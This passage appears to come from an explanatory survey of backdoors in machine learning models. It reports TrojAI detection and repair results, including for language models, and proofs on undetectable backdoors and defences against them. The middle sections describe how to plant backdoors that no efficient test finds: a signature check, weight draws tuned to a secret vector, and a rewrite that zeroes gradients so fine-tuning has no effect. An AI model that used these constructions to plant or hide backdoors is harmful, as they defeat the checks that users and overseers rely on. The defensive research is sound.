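Programs that reconstructed triggers scored 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classification, and 0.92 to 0.95 in five rounds on text tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions. A much faster method looked for statistical anomalies in the weights. It scored 0.95 on a later question-answering round but 0.75 on a round of object detectors, where trigger reconstruction scored 0.93. Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew.

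In 2024, four teams scored a perfect 1.00 on a test set of only 12 large language models, whose backdoors linked a fixed string to a fixed response. One of the winning methods, BAIT, reconstructs the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It averaged 0.98 in a test on 125 language models, most of which its developers had fine-tuned themselves.

The perfect scores did not carry over to weaker backdoors. The organisers took the best program from each of the four teams and ran it on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The scores fell, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in the question-answering round, where the typical program's score fell by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts, like the attacker in the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues.

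Programs could also become too specialised. One team's detectors did well on the image round the team built them for, but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Other teams' later programs transferred better, but many were still sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect model.

TrojAI later added rounds in which programs had to repair the models. With S for the attack success rate and A for accuracy on clean inputs, the score for a backdoored model was

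$$\frac{S_{before} - S_{after}}{S_{before}} \times \frac{A_{after}}{A_{before}}.$$

For a clean model, the organisers set the first fraction to 1, so only lost accuracy counted. For language models, they replaced accuracy with the MMLU score.

On image classifiers, one method scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. But it had learned from 288 similar networks, half of them backdoored, and few users would have such a collection. On language models, the best score on the leaderboard at the end of 2024 was 0.52. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, so even a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. The best repair lowered the backdoors' average success rate from roughly 80% to 66%.

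Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem, and that a detector built for one type of model often fails on another. They call large language models a "security crisis", despite the perfect detection scores, because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. They recommend several layers of protection, including checks on where data and models come from, filters on inputs and continuous monitoring. Their largest models had 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

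### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better engineering cannot close all of these gaps. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

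The simplest construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

The company treats part of each input as a message m and the rest, where small changes go unnoticed, as a space z for a signature. It then adds a signature check to an honestly trained model h:

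$$\tilde{h}(m, z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To use the backdoor, the company replaces z with a signature of m. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it will see a difference between the two models only if an application happens to contain a valid signature, and it would have to forge a signature to find such an application on purpose. The backdoored model is therefore as accurate as the honest one on any test the bank can run.

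This construction works for every classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also keeps the backdoor private, because a signature from one loan application does not work on another. By contrast, anyone who sees the sticker on a BadNets stop sign can copy it.

The proof covers black-box tests, which submit inputs and observe outputs, like the acceptance test in the BadNets outsourcing scenario. It doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from someone who inspects the model's weights. The signature check is an extra, undisguised component of the model. An inspector who found it could reject the model but could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

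A second result covers white-box tests, in which the inspector has all the weights and the training data. It is stronger but applies to far fewer models. One of the two training methods it covers is Random Fourier Features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i))\right)$$

The learner draws the first-layer weights $g_i$ at random, never changes them, and trains only the output weights $w_i$. A malicious learner changes only how it draws the $g_i$. It picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum of the cosines changes sign too, so the model gives the opposite answer.

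The weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who does not know k. Distinguishing them from random numbers efficiently would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. This limit applies to every method that examines weights or activations, including spectral signatures. But the backdoor is easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k.

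The white-box proof covers one other method, a similar network with a different nonlinear function. Most modern networks also train their first layer, and the researchers left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that training.

Further training cannot be relied on to remove the signature backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes how to rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but every gradient is zero. Gradient descent then leaves the whole network unchanged, including the backdoor. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network for a new task would notice that the training had no effect.

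### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The impossibility proofs concern detection, so a user may still be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The 2022 paper proposes running the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the average hardly depends on that change. The average also stays accurate if the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

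Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to the problem in 2024 with Shafer and Vafa, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their guarantees depend on the true function, which gives the correct answer for each input and which the attacker cannot alter. The idea is easiest to see if the true function f is linear. For any input x and any random vector r,

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

The user can therefore estimate the answer for x by running the model on x + r and r, and never on x itself. If x carries a trigger, adding r scrambles it. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, and x + r and r both look like ordinary inputs, each estimate is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user can repeat this with different values of r and take the median, which is very unlikely to be wrong.

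The published methods extend this idea to true functions that are close to linear or polynomial. Another method handles functions dominated by a few large Fourier coefficients, meaning that a few simple wave-like patterns describe most of the function. It recovers those patterns and uses them to build a clean replacement. All these methods need only the model's outputs.

These defences rely on the model being right on most inputs, so they should also correct rare errors that have no trigger, such as those caused by targeted poisoning. The main obstacle is the assumptions behind their guarantees. Whether a photograph shows a stop sign is not close to a linear function of its pixels, and nobody has shown that image recognition or language meets the other conditions. The guarantees are so far only a proof of principle for the models in most backdoor research.

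### When a defender can recognise a triggered input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues took a different approach in their 2024 paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They asked when a defender who has the model can tell that a particular input is the trigger, and described the problem as a game:

1. The attacker picks a function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution of ordinary inputs.
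3. The attacker picks another function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

If the functions in the class are easy to learn from examples, the defender can win by training a new model. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains the new model on them and compares its answer on the input in question with the suspect function's. Suppose training takes 1,000 examples and f* differs from f on one input in a million. The chance that any example falls where they differ is then about one in a thousand. The new model almost certainly learns the original behaviour, so it will probably disagree with f* on the trigger.

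With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends mainly on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win if ε is much smaller than one divided by this number. With realistic computing power, every class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. The researchers give decision trees as a natural case in which defence is easier than learning.

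"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that circuits of moderate size can compute. The proof uses obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for rewriting a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend, but the theorem does not show whether they are.

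The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely might pick an input on which a newly trained model would make the same mistake. A stop sign with a sticker, or a loan application with a signature hidden in its digits, is not a random draw from ordinary inputs. The attacker in the game is therefore more constrained than the one in the BadNets experiments.

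### Attackers who only supply data

The impossibility results assume an attacker who controls some part of training other than the data. The signature backdoor requires someone to build a signature check into the network, and the white-box backdoor requires control of the random numbers used in training. The obfuscation proof assumes the attacker can choose the function itself. Someone who only uploads photographs or publishes web pages can do none of this. They would have to teach the network through examples alone to verify signatures, and with ordinary training the network would probably memorise the examples without learning the general rule.

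A developer who trains the model also has defences that a customer lacks. The developer can generate the random numbers, keep the training data for inspection, and split it among separate models that vote, as Levine and Feizi proposed. A customer who wants similar assurance from an outside company could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training on the agreed data, but producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training itself. The customer would also need to verify the random numbers, because the white-box attack tampers only with them.

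The 2022 paper suggests that backdoors planted through data would probably not meet its strict definition of undetectable, and cites spectral signatures as a reason. That is weak reassurance in practice, since many later attacks get past spectral signatures. Failing to meet the definition means only that some efficient test exists, and the developer still has to find it. An attacker who supplies data also doesn't always need cryptography to hide the attack, because poisoned data can look like data collected innocently, as with the cats in hats used by Khaddaj and colleagues.
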